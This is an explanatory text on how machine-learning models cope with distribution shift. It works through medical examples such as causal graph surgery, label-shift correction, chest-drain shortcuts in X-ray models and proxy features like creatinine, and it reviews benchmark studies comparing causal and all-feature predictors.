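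Aspirin is a collider on the path S → aspirin ← smoking → cancer, so using it opens the path. Using chest pain also opens the path, because chest pain is an effect of aspirin. The only stable set is therefore the empty one, even though cancer and aspirin affect chest pain the same way at every hospital.

One remedy is to record the missing variable. If the hospital asked patients whether they smoked, then smoking, aspirin and chest pain together would form a stable set. When that isn't possible, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria propose predicting as if someone had assigned aspirin from outside, regardless of whether the patient smoked. They write this as do(Z), and in the example it gives

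P(Y | pain, do(Z)) ∝ P(Y) P(pain | Y, Z).

Neither term on the right depends on who gets aspirin. The model still uses aspirin to interpret the pain, but no longer treats aspirin as a sign of smoking. Suppose 10% of patients have cancer. Without aspirin, 60% of those with cancer and 10% of the others have chest pain, and aspirin halves both percentages. The formula then gives a patient without pain a 4.7% chance of cancer if they took no aspirin and a 7.6% chance if they did, because aspirin may be hiding the pain.

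Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria proved that this method, which they call graph surgery, works whenever a stable set exists and sometimes when only the empty set is stable. But it needs a correct graph, and hidden variables can make the required quantities impossible to estimate. In their simulations, graph surgery's error barely changed as the prescription policy varied, though ordinary regression did better when the policy stayed close to the training policy. On real bike-rental data, graph surgery had the lowest error of four methods in three of eight tests.

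Another method, from *Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018), would in this example estimate how much pain the patient would have had without aspirin and use that as a feature. This can keep more of the useful information, but it requires stronger assumptions about how the causes combine, such as that their effects are linear. A developer could also collect data at the new hospital and retrain the model there, if privacy rules and cost allow. Otherwise, the developer would have to decide whether to use the unstable features anyway, which depends on how much they are likely to change.

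### A worked example

Suppose Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A core feature W agrees with Y 80% of the time, and Z agrees with Y 90% of the time in training. W and Z are independent given Y. At deployment, Z agrees with Y at some other rate q, while everything else stays the same, so this is an association shift.

The best predictor on the training data adds the log-odds from both features. W contributes odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4 (log-odds of ln 4 ≈ 1.39) for the value it indicates, and Z contributes odds of 0.9/0.1 = 9 (ln 9 ≈ 2.20). When the features agree, the predictor gives their shared value a probability of 36/37 ≈ 97%. When they conflict, it gives the value Z indicates a probability of 9/(9 + 4) ≈ 69%. It therefore always predicts the value Z indicates, so its accuracy at deployment is q.

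A predictor that drops Z is right 80% of the time whatever q is, so keeping Z gives higher accuracy only if q is above 0.80. If nothing changes, q is 0.90 and dropping Z lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. If Z becomes uninformative, q is 0.50 and keeping Z gives accuracy thirty points lower than dropping it.

Accuracy ignores how confident the predictor was. Log loss takes this into account by charging −ln p, where p is the probability that the predictor gave to the correct answer. For the predictor that uses both features, the four possible cases are:

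| Z | W | Probability of this case | p | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.8q | 36/37 | 0.027 |
| right | wrong | 0.2q | 9/13 | 0.368 |
| wrong | right | 0.8(1 − q) | 4/13 | 1.179 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.2(1 − q) | 1/37 | 3.611 |

The average loss is 0.8 × 0.027 + 0.2 × 0.368 ≈ 0.095 when Z is right and 0.8 × 1.179 + 0.2 × 3.611 ≈ 1.665 when it is wrong. The expected loss is therefore

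0.095q + 1.665(1 − q) = 1.665 − 1.570q.

Without Z, the expected loss is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.500. Keeping Z is better if 1.665 − 1.570q < 0.500, that is, if q is above about 0.74.

If q is between 0.74 and 0.80, keeping Z gives more wrong answers but better probabilities. W never changes the predictor's answer, but it lowers the predictor's confidence when the two features conflict, and only log loss reflects that. A developer who needs yes-or-no answers should therefore use the accuracy threshold, while one who passes probabilities to a doctor might prefer the log-loss threshold.

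### Average, worst case and equal loss

Developers often deploy a model in many places where the agreement rate q differs, and they may have different aims for it. Let R_q(f) be the expected loss of predictor f at agreement rate q.

- **Best average:** make the mean of R_q(f) over the expected deployments as small as possible.
- **Best worst case:** make the largest R_q(f) as small as possible.
- **Equal loss:** consider only predictors for which R_q(f) is the same everywhere, and choose the one with the lowest loss.

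The table applies these aims to three groups of ten hospitals, using accuracy. Dropping Z gives 80% at every hospital.

| Values of q | Average accuracy with Z | Lowest accuracy with Z | Best average | Best worst case | Equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 at nine, 0.85 at one | 89.5% | 85% | keep Z | keep Z | drop Z |
| 0.90 at eight, 0.50 at two | 82% | 50% | keep Z | drop Z | drop Z |
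| 0.90 at five, 0.50 at five | 70% | 50% | drop Z | drop Z | drop Z |

In the first group, requiring equal loss lowers accuracy at every hospital, including the worst one, but makes performance more predictable. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) note in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* that guarantees about a risk-invariant predictor's performance under one distribution carry over to the others in the family. They also show how to identify the best risk-invariant predictor when the core features carry all of the label's influence on the input. This predictor is the one that performs best in a population where Z and Y are unrelated (here, q = 0.50). Z is useless in that population, so the predictor relies on W.

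A developer can also keep Z but reduce its weight. In the third group, Z agrees with Y 70% of the time on average. A predictor that weights Z accordingly would follow W whenever the two conflict, so its accuracy would be 80%, the same as without Z. But its average log loss would be 0.447, compared with 0.500 without Z and 0.566 with the weight learned in training. At the hospitals where q is 0.50, its log loss would be 0.558, so a developer concerned with the worst case would still drop Z.

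The conflict between average and worst-case performance also appears in real data. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather, training on one season and testing on the other three. A model with all the weather features had an average squared error of 51 in the new seasons. A model restricted to humidity and wind speed, which an algorithm had selected as stable, averaged 58, but its errors ranged over only 35 points, compared with 105 for the full model. The restricted features may not have been stable, since the graph that Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria proposed for the same data has no stable set.

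Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, suggest a compromise. The developer chooses a proportion, α, and minimizes the loss that the model stays within at that proportion of deployments. Setting α to 1 minimizes the worst-case loss. In the second group of hospitals, keeping Z is better if α is 0.8, because the model that uses Z has an error rate of only 10% at eight of the ten. Dropping Z is better if α is 0.9, because the model must also do well at one of the other two hospitals. Estimating these proportions precisely requires data from many sites.

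### Choosing a plausible range of shifts

Calculating the break-even point first helps because the developer then has to judge only whether q will fall below it. Suppose that in the worked example Z will either keep its 90% agreement or become uninformative. Keeping Z as a feature gives higher average accuracy if the chance that it becomes uninformative is below 25%, and lower average log loss if that chance is below about 39%. A developer who thinks the chance is 5% doesn't need a more precise estimate.

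Records from different sites and years show how much q has varied. Staff may know about changes that the records don't yet reflect, such as new equipment, a different screening policy or a revised definition of the disease. The loss in performance also depends on the kind of change. When Clark and colleagues tested their network on images with no watermarks, its AUC was 0.863, compared with 0.790 when watermarks were present but unrelated to the animal. A developer who expects hospitals to abandon a mark should therefore expect a smaller loss than one who expects them to use it at random.

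Critics often say that worst-case methods prepare for changes that will never happen. The family of shifts in Makar and colleagues' paper allows any relation between Z and Y, including q = 0, where Z is always wrong. This would require a hospital to mark only its healthy patients. Some benchmarks include a reversal almost as extreme. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) uses Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits in which colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one group of images, 80% in another and 10% in a third. Eastwood and colleagues argue that optimizing for such cases makes models too conservative.

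Restricting the range of shifts is risky because the model has no guarantee outside that range. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria therefore prefer to allow changes of any size when failures would be dangerous. The chosen range also largely determines whether a feature is kept. In the worked example, a developer who plans for the worst case drops Z if the lowest value in the range is 0.79 and keeps it if the lowest value is 0.81. Either decision follows from a guess about the range, so presenting it as a mathematical result would be misleading.

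Evidence from existing datasets suggests that harmful shifts are less common than the theory assumes, but the datasets may be unrepresentative. Nastl and Hardt, whose models did better in new domains when they used all available features, stress that the guarantee for causal features concerns the worst case under arbitrarily large changes. In their simulations, causal features did better only after a strong shift. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the real datasets and found that many non-causal features had barely changed their relation to the label, while several supposedly causal ones had changed a lot, so models that used every feature were bound to do well. In their own simulation, reversing the effect of the non-causal features was enough to make the causal model better.

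In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) found that most leading benchmarks lack shifts that would make spurious features harmful. They suggest looking for data from natural disruptions, such as a pandemic. Good benchmark results with a feature are therefore weak evidence for keeping it, unless the benchmark includes the change the developer expects.

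Average results can also hide harm within a single deployment. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that pooling different kinds of examples can make spurious correlations look harmless. In the worked example, a hospital's overall q of 0.82 might combine a q of 0.90 for 80% of its patients with a q of 0.50 for the rest. Keeping Z would raise overall accuracy by two percentage points but lower accuracy for the remaining 20% of patients by thirty.

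## Features that cause the label and features the label causes

Age and body mass often affect both a disease and the test doctors use to detect it. Blaas and colleagues give the example of body mass index and left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. A high index can cause the thickening, and both affect the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. If Z is the index, Y the thickening and X the ECG, the causal arrows are Z → Y, Z → X and Y → X.

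Many published ECG and X-ray models use only the recording or the image, even when the dataset lists the patient's age and sex. Some developers train their models to ignore such features. Either choice can make a model less reliable if the patient population changes.

### Why a model may need a cause of the label

In a population shift, P(Z) changes but the risk at each value of Z does not. By Bayes' rule,

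P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | Z) P(X | Y, Z) / P(X | Z).

Neither term in the numerator changes, and the denominator is the sum of the numerator over the values of Y, so the correct prediction from X and Z stays the same. A model without Z has to average over the kinds of patient who could have produced the recording:

P(Y | X) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z | X).

The last term depends on how common each value of Z is, so the average changes with the population. A model that learned the old average will then be wrong.

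The simulation in which Blaas and colleagues reversed the relation between X and Y shows how large the error can be. X is a single reading with a standard deviation of 1 around the averages below.

| | Patients without Z | Patients with Z |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the disease | 20% | 90% |
| Average reading if healthy | −1 | 3 |
| Average reading if sick | 1 | −3 |

Under the paper's formula, 20% of patients in this simulation and 15% in the next are without the disease, but the reported results fit only if these are the percentages of patients with the disease.

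A reading of 2 suggests disease in a patient without Z and health in a patient with Z. In training, 40% of patients had Z, and a patient with this reading had a 71% chance of disease. In a population where 90% have Z, the chance is 18%. Once we also know whether the patient has Z, the chance is 93% without Z and almost zero with it, in either population.

As Z became more common, the model without Z eventually did worse than always guessing the more common outcome. The values in the table imply that if 90% of patients have Z, the model without Z is right 79% of the time, compared with 83% for always predicting disease and 99% for a model that also uses Z.

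Blaas and colleagues also tried hiding Z more thoroughly with Makar and colleagues' method, which trains a model so that its internal representation of X is independent of Z. The resulting model was sometimes better and sometimes worse than the ordinary model without Z, and its performance generally did not hold up under the shift. This happened even though they chose the method's settings by accuracy across the shifted populations, which a developer could not normally do.

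### When adding the cause makes little difference, or does harm

In the second, milder simulation, the disease affected 15% of patients without Z and 30% of those with it. Among patients without Z, readings averaged −1 in the healthy and 0.92 in the sick. Among those with Z, the averages were 0.07 and 1.38. A higher reading therefore indicated disease in both groups, which helps explain why leaving Z out mattered so little, though including it did no harm.

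The third simulation used an association shift, with Z and Y sharing a hidden cause. The disease affected 22% of patients throughout. In training, Z was present in 20% of sick patients and 80% of healthy ones, so a patient with Z had a 7% chance of disease before considering the reading. If those two percentages swap at deployment, the chance rises to 53%, but a model that uses Z would still start from 7%.

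Neither the model with Z nor the one without it was reliable in this simulation. Which did better depended on the exact parameters and the size of the shift, so adding Z could worsen performance. Makar and colleagues' method was slightly more robust than the ordinary model without Z, as expected of a method designed for this kind of shift.

Developers therefore need to know which kind of shift they face. If they have some labelled records from the new site, they can compare how common the disease is at each value of Z in the two sites. Similar rates support giving Z to the model. Without such records, they have to rely on medical knowledge, such as evidence that the risk of heart disease at a given age is the same in two countries.

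### A test on heart recordings

Blaas and colleagues then used PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 ten-second ECGs from 18,885 patients. They trained two versions of a neural network to detect four kinds of abnormality: heart attacks, thickened heart muscle, disturbed electrical conduction, and changes in the part of the signal that follows each beat. One version used only the ECG, and the other also used the patient's age.

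To simulate an older population, they drew subsets of the test recordings in which the share of patients over 74 rose in steps from 25%, as in the training data, to 90%. They confirmed that each abnormality's frequency within each age group stayed about the same. This was a population shift, so the theory favoured adding age.

Adding age gave small, inconsistent improvements under the shift for some abnormalities, mainly heart attacks and conduction problems. It did not lower the AUC on the original or the shifted data. Both versions generally performed worse on older patients, but this doesn't necessarily mean that either had learned the wrong relationship, since abnormalities may be harder to detect in older people.

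One possible explanation is that the network could already estimate age from the ECG, but a separate model trained to do so explained only 64% of the variation in age. Blaas and colleagues suggest that the disease may affect the signal much more strongly than age affects the disease, as in their second simulation. The network may also have failed to learn to use age correctly.

The results support adding age as a low-risk precaution under this kind of shift, but are weak evidence that doing so matters much in practice. All the recordings came from the same collection, so the test did not include the other changes that can come with a move to a new hospital.

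### Symptoms and changes in prevalence

Cough, fever and a shadow on an X-ray are effects of pneumonia, so a rule that kept only causes of the label would discard most of the evidence doctors use to diagnose it. Symptoms are valid predictors as long as the disease produces them in the same way at deployment as in training, and they remain as common among people without it, so that P(X|Y) stays the same.

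The disease may still become more or less common. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and used during a winter outbreak. A change in P(Y) alone is called label shift. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), label shift is a reasonable assumption when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms.

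Label shift adds an arrow from the shift node S to Y, so no set of features passes the stability test. But the change is easy to correct because only the prevalence is out of date. If π is the prevalence in training and π* is the prevalence at deployment, then

new odds = old odds × [π* / (1 − π*)] / [π / (1 − π)].

Suppose that 80% of patients with pneumonia have a cough, compared with 8% of other patients. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a patient with a cough has about a 1% chance of pneumonia (odds of 0.010). If the prevalence rises to 5%, the formula multiplies the odds by about 53, which gives odds of 0.53 and a probability of 34%. The cough is as informative as before, and the model needs no retraining.

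Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate the new prevalence, π*, without any new diagnoses. In this example, a model that flags everyone with a cough would flag a fraction 0.80π* + 0.08(1 − π*) of patients. If it flags 11.6% of them in January, π* must be 5%. The method works with any model, even an inaccurate one, as long as the training data include every class and the model's outputs distinguish between the classes. A more accurate model gives a more precise estimate.

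Correcting individual predictions is harder because the formula assumes the original probabilities were right. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) therefore recommends first calibrating the model on held-out training data. Calibration adjusts the probabilities so that, for example, about 30% of patients given a 30% risk have the disease. A change in prevalence can also affect which cut-off is chosen for a diagnosis and how the model's performance is assessed, according to *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026).

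### When the symptoms themselves change

A new variant of a virus can cause different symptoms from earlier variants. *Symptom prevalence, duration, and risk of hospital admission* compared two groups of 4,990 vaccinated people with symptomatic COVID-19, matched for age, sex and number of vaccine doses. One group caught the virus when the delta variant was dominant, and the other when omicron was. *A Comprehensive Review of COVID-19-Related Olfactory Deficiency* reports that 52.7% of the delta group and 16.7% of the omicron group lost their sense of smell.

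Correcting for prevalence would not help here and could mislead. Suppose that 20% of the people using a symptom-tracking app have omicron, and that 3% of those without COVID-19 report a loss of smell. About 5.7% of all users would then report it. An analyst who still used the delta figure would estimate that only 5.5% had COVID-19.

Symptoms and test results can also vary with the mix of patients. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests. In a third of them, the share of sick people the test detected, or of healthy people it cleared, varied with how common the disease was. This may be because clinics with more cases also see more advanced ones. P(Y) and P(X|Y) then change together, so the simple correction is only approximate.

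Recording another feature can sometimes solve this problem. In one study of an exercise test for coronary artery disease, a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in patients with a systolic blood pressure of 100–140, but by only 3.8 in those with a higher pressure. A model that used only the test result would become unreliable if the mix of blood pressures changed. One that also used blood pressure could weight the result correctly for each patient's pressure.

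### Chest drains

A collapsed lung (pneumothorax) causes both its symptoms and, through the diagnosis, the drain that doctors insert to treat it, so both are effects of the label. Symptoms can appear before the diagnosis, but doctors insert the drain only afterwards, so it can't help them make the diagnosis.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH's archive of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes, noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain, and then recorded which collapsed lungs in the test set did have a drain.

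The network's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with drains and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC of 0.87 hid this gap because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains. The cases with drains were also less urgent, since a collapsed lung is usually benign once treated but can be fatal if untreated. A hospital that relied on the overall AUC could therefore have bought a tool that performed worst on the patients in most danger.

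*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found a similar gap, an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. But such gaps don't prove that a network uses the drain. Doctors might be more likely to drain large collapses, which are also easier to see.

Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, tested several algorithms on 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs and recorded the size of each lung collapse. Of the patients with one collapsed lung, 74.9% had drains, compared with 12.7% of patients with none. One algorithm had an AUC of 0.767 for collapsed lungs with drains and 0.601 for those without. It did no better than chance at distinguishing collapsed lungs without drains from healthy lungs with drains, whatever the size of the collapse.

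A later version scored 0.892 with drains and 0.831 without. Its training data included outlines of the collapsed area for every positive case, up from 47% in the earlier version. The outlines probably directed the algorithm towards the lung, but the later version also used images from additional hospitals, which may explain some of the improvement.

Editing the images gives more direct evidence. *RadEdit* (2023) used an image generator to erase the collapsed lung from X-rays while leaving the drain in place. One network was trained on an archive in which only 1% of images showed a drain without a collapsed lung. It classified 93.3% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 17.9% of the edited ones. Flaws in the editing are unlikely to explain most of this drop, because accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 81.7% for a second network, which was trained on a different archive to detect collapsed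 lungs and to outline both them and the drains.

Newer models that learn from both images and radiology reports have not eliminated the problem. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of them, and five did better on images with drains. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had performed no better than chance at detecting collapsed lungs in another dataset. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on one model's internal representation and found a much smaller gap, with AUCs of 0.840 and 0.812. But software had supplied the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images they inspected.

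Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, treat the drain as a prevalence problem. In their training data, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, as did 25% of patients without a collapsed lung. If the two groups are the same size, 75% of images with a drain show a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of images without a drain. A network learns these two prevalences. The formula for label shift can reset both to 50%, which lowers a 50% prediction to 25% if there is a drain and raises it to 75% if there is none.

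Kina and Petersen applied this idea by recalibrating a trained network separately for images with and without drains. Before recalibration, its AUC was 0.995 when the drain matched the diagnosis and 0.23 when the two conflicted, so it usually ranked healthy patients with drains above sick patients without them. After recalibration, the AUC was 0.73 in both cases. The network had therefore learned something about the lung, although its original predictions mostly reflected the drain.

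This correction requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. Patients awaiting a first diagnosis have no drain, so they would all receive the same adjustment, which could make their probabilities more accurate but would normally leave their ranking unchanged. The rise from 0.23 to 0.73 comes from comparing patients with drains to patients without them, so a diagnostic tool would gain less from the correction. A developer of such a tool should instead measure how well it separates sick from healthy patients when none of them has a drain.

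## Features that share a cause with the label

Some features predict a label because the two share a cause, even though neither affects the other. For example, damaged kidneys clear less creatinine, a waste product, from the blood, so its level rises. They also produce less of a hormone needed to make red blood cells, which can cause anaemia. Creatinine therefore predicts anaemia. If a hospital has creatinine results but no direct measure of kidney damage, the creatinine level is a proxy, an observed feature that carries information about an unobserved cause of the label.

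A survey answer can be a proxy too. People with few savings are more likely to say they worry about money and to miss a rent payment. A housing charity that can't see people's savings can use the answer to predict who will need help.

In *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, Zuo and Wang (2026) give laboratory values and survey answers as typical proxies, and note that changes in measurement or reporting can weaken them. A laboratory might switch to a less precise test, or a survey might replace anonymous forms with interviews, where people might not admit money worries. The stability test would reject either proxy after such a change, as it rejected vitamin D when frailty was the hidden cause. But the test doesn't show how large the change must be before a model does better without the proxy.

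### How much disruption a proxy can withstand

Zuo and Wang answer this for a simple linear model. Let C₁ be an unobserved cause of the label, C₂ an observed cause, and Z the proxy (which they call X):

Y = C₁ + C₂ + e

Z = C₁ − C₂ + u

The noise terms e and u and the two causes are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. In the kidney example, Y could be the severity of anaemia, C₁ kidney damage, C₂ age and Z creatinine. Age enters the second equation with a minus sign because muscles produce creatinine and older people tend to have less muscle. (Kidneys do decline with age, so treating C₁ and C₂ as independent is a simplification.)

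A model given only age predicts C₂. Its error is C₁ + e, so its expected squared error is 1 + 1 = 2.

Creatinine helps because adding age to it gives Z + C₂ = C₁ + u, a noisy reading of kidney damage. Half of the variance in this reading is noise, so the best estimate of C₁ is half the reading. The prediction becomes

C₂ + (Z + C₂)/2 = 1.5C₂ + 0.5Z.

Its error is C₁/2 − u/2 + e, so its expected squared error is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1 = 1.5. The table shows how both models perform if they learn these weights from unshifted data and something then changes.

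| Change at deployment | Error with C₂ alone | Error with C₂ and Z | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 | keep Z |
| Noise of variance v added to Z | 2 | 1.5 + v/4 | keep Z if v is below 2 |
| Noise added to C₂ | 2 | 1.5 | keep Z |
| Mean of C₁ moves by δ | 2 + δ² | 1.5 + δ²/4 | keep Z |

Dropping creatinine helps only when v exceeds 2, which means the variance of the noise in Z must more than triple from its original value of 1.

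A change in the average amount of kidney damage never makes it better to drop creatinine. If the new patients have worse kidneys, the age-only model's predictions are off by the whole difference, δ, on average. These patients also have higher creatinine, and the model that includes it gives it a weight of one half, so its predictions are off by only δ/2. The advantage of keeping creatinine grows from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.75δ². No set of features is stable under this shift, because the hidden cause affects the label directly, but the set with creatinine is still much better than age alone.

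A developer who can refit the model doesn't have to drop a proxy that has become noisier. The best weight on Z falls from 1/2 to 1/(2 + v), and the expected squared error becomes 2 − 1/(2 + v), which is always below the error of 2 without Z. With v = 4, the old weight gives an error of 2.5 and the new weight gives 1.83. To refit, the developer needs either labelled data from the new setting or a way to learn how noisy the proxy has become.

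### Choosing features from unlabelled data

Zuo and Wang propose a method that decides separately for each environment, such as a hospital or a day, which features to use. It needs labelled data from several training environments but only unlabelled inputs from the new one:

1. Fit a predictor for each candidate set of features on all the training data.
2. Summarize the features in each training environment, for example by their standard deviations and correlations.
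3. Measure every predictor's error in every training environment.
4. Train a selector, such as a small decision tree, to pick a predictor with a low error from the summary alone.
5. In the new environment, compute the summary and use the predictor that the selector picks.

In the kidney example, a hospital can tell from unlabelled inputs, without diagnosing anyone, whether the model should drop creatinine. Creatinine normally has a variance of 3 and age a variance of 1, a difference of 2. Extra noise in the test, with variance v, raises the difference to 2 + v. If average kidney damage hasn't changed, the model should drop creatinine when the difference exceeds 4.

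In simulations with all three kinds of shift from the table, the method's average squared error was 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always keeping the proxy and 3.38 for always dropping it. With few training environments and very noisy labels, it did worse than always keeping the proxy (2.80 against 2.49). It also can't learn when to drop a proxy if the proxy worked in every training environment.

Zuo and Wang then tested their method on two real datasets. The first contains hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., over 730 days, with four weather features, and each day is an environment. The second contains 1.66 million census records, with the logarithm of income as the label, and each US state and Puerto Rico is an environment. They compared their method with least squares on every feature, with anchor regression, which gives up some accuracy for robustness to shifts, and with a more flexible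 predictor whose weights all vary with the summary. The table gives the mean squared error on days or states held out of training.

| Method | Bike rentals | Log income |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, every feature | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| Features chosen per environment | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| All weights vary with environment | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

Choosing features lowered the error by about 4% for bike rentals and 0.4% for income. The income improvement is too small to matter, since the errors varied far more than that between groups of states. Letting every weight vary did better on both datasets, much as refitting works better than dropping a feature in the kidney example.

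The more flexible predictor is also riskier. When Zuo and Wang replaced its learned summary of each state with a simpler fixed one, its average error on the income data almost doubled, to 1.18, mainly because its predictions for Alaska were very inaccurate. The feature-choosing method's error stayed at 0.615. In simulations, the feature-choosing method also beat the flexible predictor when the data included five or more irrelevant features, or when the training shifts were much milder than those at deployment.

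### Two shifts that leave the same trace

Unlabelled data can't always show whether a proxy still works. Suppose a hospital finds that the variance of its creatinine results has risen from 3 to 7, while their average and their relationship to age haven't changed. The laboratory may have switched to a less precise test, adding noise of variance 4 to Z. Or the hospital may have started to treat patients whose kidneys vary more, adding the same variance to C₁.

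With normally distributed variables, age and creatinine have the same joint distribution whether the test or the patients have changed. The model that uses creatinine has an expected squared error of 2.5 in both cases. But the age-only model has an error of 2 if the test has changed and 6 if the patients have, so the hospital should drop creatinine in the first case and keep it in the second. No rule based only on age and creatinine can choose correctly in both.

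The same problem arises with averages. Average creatinine may rise because patients have worse kidneys or because a new machine reads high. Zuo and Wang simulated both pairs of shifts, and their method's error was between that of always keeping the proxy and that of always dropping it. The hospital needs information from outside the data, which it may be able to get by asking the laboratory whether it changed its test.

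### The case for using only causes

Some researchers would avoid the problem by restricting models to causes of the label. The argument for this restriction is strongest when every cause has been measured. If the hospital recorded kidney damage as well as age, it could predict C₁ + C₂, with an expected squared error of 1. That error would stay the same however the patients or the laboratory changed, as long as kidney damage and age still produced anaemia in the same way.

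If a predictor gives creatinine a weight b, its error rises by b²v when the test becomes noisier, where v is the variance of the added noise and has no upper limit. Once both causes are known, creatinine adds nothing in training, because conditioning on them closes every path between creatinine (Z) and the label (Y). Leaving creatinine out then protects against a noisier test without reducing accuracy in training.

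The general result covers any shift that preserves the way the label arises from its causes, C. If the noise in the label is additive, the prediction from C alone minimizes the largest expected squared error,

sup_P E_P[(Y − f(C, Z))²],

over all functions f of the causes and the other features. As Nastl and Hardt emphasize, this guarantee assumes that the data include every direct cause.

Developers often don't know which features cause the label. Invariant causal prediction, a method from 2016, looks for these features by testing, for every set of features, whether the label's distribution given that set is the same in all training environments. It keeps only the features that appear in every set that passes. The full set of direct causes should pass, so a feature that appears in every passing set should be a direct cause.

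Testing sets of features doesn't work for images, because a single pixel rarely causes anything. Invariant risk minimization, from 2019, instead trains a model to build an internal representation for which the same classifier is best in every training environment. Suppose a hospital mark is a strong sign of pneumonia in one group of hospitals and a weak sign in another. The best weight for the mark then differs between the groups, so a representation that includes it would fail the requirement.

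Both methods can fail when a cause is missing from the data. If average kidney damage differs between hospitals by δ, the average severity of anaemia given age is C₂ + δ, and given age and creatinine it is (3C₂ + Z + δ)/2. Both averages depend on δ, so no set of features passes the test, and invariant causal prediction has to predict the same value for everyone. It also found no invariant set in the bike rental data, where its error was 47.44, compared with 35.08 for ordinary least squares.

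A missing cause also changes which model is safest in the worst case. Suppose that kidney damage can shift by any amount but the creatinine test stays the same. The prediction 2C₂ + Z equals C₁ + C₂ + u, so its expected squared error is 2 however much kidney damage shifts, while the age-only model's error has no limit. The safest model therefore relies on the proxy more heavily than an ordinarily trained model would. If the test can change instead, the safest model ignores the proxy. Planning for the worst case doesn't by itself favour causes over proxies.

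### What happened in 16 prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested the rule on tables of survey, census, school and hospital data. For each of the 16 tasks, they used existing research to sort the features into nested groups. For diabetes, the clear causes were education, past smoking, sex and marital status. A broader group of possible causes added features such as obesity, diet and exercise, which may lead to diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. The full set added effects of diabetes, such as high blood pressure, and all remaining features.

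One study trained many kinds of model on different groups of features, tuned them on data from the training domain, and measured their accuracy in a new domain, such as a different racial group for diabetes. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate in the new domain, or tied within the margin of error. Their accuracy usually dropped no more between domains than the accuracy of models restricted to clear causes, and in seven tasks it dropped significantly less.

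Effects of the label also helped, although they were unreliable on their own. In the five tasks that had them, models using only these features did about as well in the training domain as always guessing the same answer, and in two tasks these models did extremely badly in the new domain. In all five tasks, though, adding the effects to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain.

The clear causes contained little information, which partly explains the result. Nastl and Hardt counted only five of 7,491 features as clear causes of death in hospital. In seven of the 16 tasks, models restricted to clear causes did little more than predict the most common label. Such a model can look robust because its accuracy has almost no room to fall.

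*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate the effect of adding possible causes from the effect of adding everything else. It uses the same groups of features on a subset of the tasks. The table gives average accuracy in the new domains.

| Model | Clear causes | Clear and possible causes | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
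| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

For the decision trees, almost all of the improvement came from adding possible causes. The remaining features raised the trees' accuracy by 0.3 percentage points but slightly lowered the neural network's. These averages are stronger evidence against discarding every feature whose causal role is uncertain than against discarding those that are clearly not causes.

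Methods designed to find stable relationships did not support the rule either. In the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run them, invariant risk minimization and related methods did not improve on standard models trained on clear and possible causes. Invariant causal prediction identified any causes in only one of six tasks.

Misclassified features are unlikely to explain the findings. Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison after removing or adding single features, and tried 500 random feature subsets for each task. The only exception was the task of predicting whether students would answer a question correctly. Leaving out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding, improved accuracy in the new domain. That skill is plainly a cause of the outcome, so the exception doesn't support using only causes either.

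### Hidden confounding as an explanation

Reddy and colleagues attribute these results to hidden confounders that vary between environments. Suppose a drug speeds recovery, but hospitals with sicker patients use more of it. Within each hospital, patients who receive more of the drug recover faster. In the pooled data, patients who receive more may appear to recover more slowly because they tend to be sicker.

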